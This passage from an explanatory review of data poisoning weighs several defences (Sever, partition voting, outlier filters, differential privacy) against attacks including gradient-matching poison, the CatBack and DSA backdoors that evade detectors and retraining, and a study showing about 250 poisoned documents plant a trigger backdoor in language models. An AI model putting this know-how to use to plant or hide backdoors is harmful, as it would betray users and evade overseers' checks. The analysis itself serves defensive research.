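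Sever was less effective against poison clipped to the normal range. On the convolutional network, it removed 42% of the damage from unrestricted poison but only 26% from clipped poison. At a poisoning rate of 10%, those shares fell to 18% and 9%. The attack from 2022, which kept its images close to real ones, was even harder to filter. Sever reduced its damage to the two networks by about an eighth, and discarding the 3% of examples with the highest loss reduced it by about 1%.

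Another defence splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that a poisoned example can influence only one vote. With 0.8% poison and 1,200 parts, it cut the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 2.77 points to 1.66. But each model trained on only a few dozen images, and accuracy without an attack fell from 99.13% to 95.53%. If the 1.66 points are measured from that lower figure, the defended system was less accurate under attack than the undefended one. For logistic regression, the defence improved accuracy under attack, because it lowered accuracy without an attack by only about one point.

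The attacker in these tests knew the network's design and the clean training data, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may not be realistic. When the poisoned images were restricted to valid pixel values, a poisoning rate of 3% lowered the networks' accuracy on MNIST by about 3 to 6 percentage points. That is a serious loss for a system that normally misclassifies one or two images in a hundred, but the attacker had to coordinate 1,260 poisoned images to cause it.

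### Filtering by a network's internal features

Raw pixels are a poor basis for judging whether an image is unusual, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every value without changing what it shows. Defenders therefore often use a trained network's internal features, usually from the last layer before the output, where images of the same kind tend to lie close together. A photograph of a dog labelled as a frog should land among the dogs, far from the centre of the frog class, so a distance filter can discard it.

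This works less well when the labels are correct and the images are barely altered. Geiping and colleagues studied a targeted attack of this type that aims to get one chosen image misclassified without adding it to the training set. The attack makes small changes to genuine images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the chosen image's gradient would with the wrong label. Training on the altered images then changes the network roughly as training on the mislabelled image would. No single poisoned image has to resemble the target, and the poisoned images are spread through their class much like clean ones.

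In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack altered 2,000 training images (4% of the total), all from one class of 5,000. The table shows what an outlier filter removed, averaged over six runs.

| Images removed | Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned images expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 252 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 533 | 400 |

The filter did slightly better than random selection, but removing 500 images only reduced the poisoned share of the class from 40% to 39%. This test used an unusually large amount of poison, and the attack succeeded with much less in others. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the training images caused the model to misclassify the target in 80% of trials.

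Differentially private training is an alternative to filtering that limits how much the network can learn from any one example, by capping each example's gradient and adding noise. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, however, getting the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. Feldman's account would predict this loss, since preventing a network from memorising poison also prevents it from memorising rare genuine images.

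When the researchers uploaded a poisoned dataset to a commercial training service without knowing which network it used, the target received the attacker's label in only one of five runs.

### Backdoors that look normal, and one that seeks out empty space

Some of the recent evidence on networks concerns backdoors, which Cinà and colleagues treat as separate from indiscriminate and targeted attacks. A hidden pattern, called the trigger, activates the backdoor. Clean data rarely or never contain the trigger, so few or no genuine examples counteract its link to the attacker's label.

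*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents such an attack for tables that mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. The attack converts each category to a number, finds a single set of changes that can be added to any row, and then converts the numbers back to categories. It sets any value that would fall outside a column's normal range to the nearest end of that range. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack usually succeeded on more than 95% of triggered inputs, across five datasets and four types of model.

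The researchers then looked for the poison with two common outlier detectors. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags rows that become separated from the rest after only a few splits. DBSCAN groups rows in dense regions and flags those that belong to no group.

| Dataset and detector | Poisoned rows flagged | Clean rows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 (2%) |
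| Census income, DBSCAN | 94 of 520 (18%) | 14,204 of 25,528 (56%) |
| Forest cover, Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 (2%) |
| Forest cover, DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) | 63,079 of 455,513 (14%) |

In three of the four tests, a poisoned row was less likely to be flagged than a clean one. On the forest data, Isolation Forest found none of the poisoned rows, while picking rows at random would have found about 186. One possible reason is masking, since the poisoned rows form a dense group of their own if the same changes push many of them towards the same values.

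Methods designed for networks had mixed results. One scores each example by its position along the direction in which the network's internal features vary most. It failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the attack was at its most conspicuous setting and the defender knew the poisoning rate, but it mostly worked on the smallest dataset. Another method removes neurons from the trained network and then briefly retrains it. This cut the attack's success rate to between 0.15% and 25% for one type of model on three datasets, but was much less effective on larger datasets and for another type of model. Tajalli and colleagues describe all four specialised defences they tested as failures, which is too strong for these two.

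Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, took the opposite approach and steered the triggered images into regions where clean data are sparse. Their reasoning resembles the earlier account of outvoting for ambiguous samples. Suppose 1% of an ideal classifier's training images are poisoned, and no clean image in some region has the attacker's label. The classifier will choose that label only where the poison is at least 99 times as concentrated as the clean data, each measured relative to its own total. This is much easier to achieve where clean data are sparse, and using such a region also leaves the classification of clean images largely unchanged.

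The triggered images are outliers only by this measure of density. The attack changes each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, so a person would see an ordinary photograph. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the network gave every triggered image the attacker's label. Retraining the network on a small clean set, a standard way to erase backdoors, lowered the attack's success rate to 79.4% and those of six rival attacks to below 9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean set, which contains few or no images from the sparse region, so retraining does little to change the network's predictions there.

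A defence applied before training did much better, cutting the attack's success rate to 17%. This undermines the paper's broader claim that fine-tuning, pruning, detection and inspection all fail to neutralise the attack. The attack also depends on having a good model of the clean data. In a similar retraining test, its success rate was 79% when the attacker designed the trigger with a capable network and 13% with a very small one. None of the four detection methods in the main tests directly measured how sparse the clean data were around each training image, though this property should reveal the poison.

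The two backdoors show that poison can work without being an outlier, but that being one can help it survive. A filter that discards isolated examples would probably miss the poisoned table rows. It might catch the images placed in sparse regions, but only if it measured distance in features similar to those the attacker used.

### A fixed number of documents in a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a very large collection of documents, many of them from the public web. An attacker's share of a collection with billions of documents is bound to be tiny, and one might expect a larger collection to dilute the poison until it has no effect.

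*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant one kind of backdoor stayed nearly constant as model size increased. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

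About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably. The amount of clean training text grew in proportion to model size, so 250 documents made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training data.

| Model size | Training text | Share of it in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | about 12 billion tokens | about 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | about 260 billion tokens | about 0.00016% |

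This result concerns a backdoor, so it does not show that 250 strange documents can make a language model worse at answering ordinary questions or shift its behaviour on inputs without the trigger. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy everywhere has to overcome clean examples everywhere, so the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of clean data. Extra clean text does little to counteract a backdoor because it contains no examples of the trigger. The second row of the table on memorised labels shows a similar pattern: a hundred times as much clean data left the same share of inputs within reach of five wrong labels.

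The behaviour in the study, producing gibberish, was also simple to teach and measure. A subtler change, such as inserting a particular flaw into computer code, could require quite a different number of documents. The largest model was small compared with leading systems, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant at their scale.

These particular documents should be easy to filter. Random tokens are about as improbable as text can be, so a filter that scores how predictable each passage is would probably flag them, provided it looked beyond the normal opening. But an attacker needs gibberish in the documents only if the goal is to make the model produce gibberish. Documents that teach a model to give fluent but false answers after a trigger could be as predictable as any other text on the web, so the filter could miss them. A stricter filter would also discard genuine text in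 rare languages.
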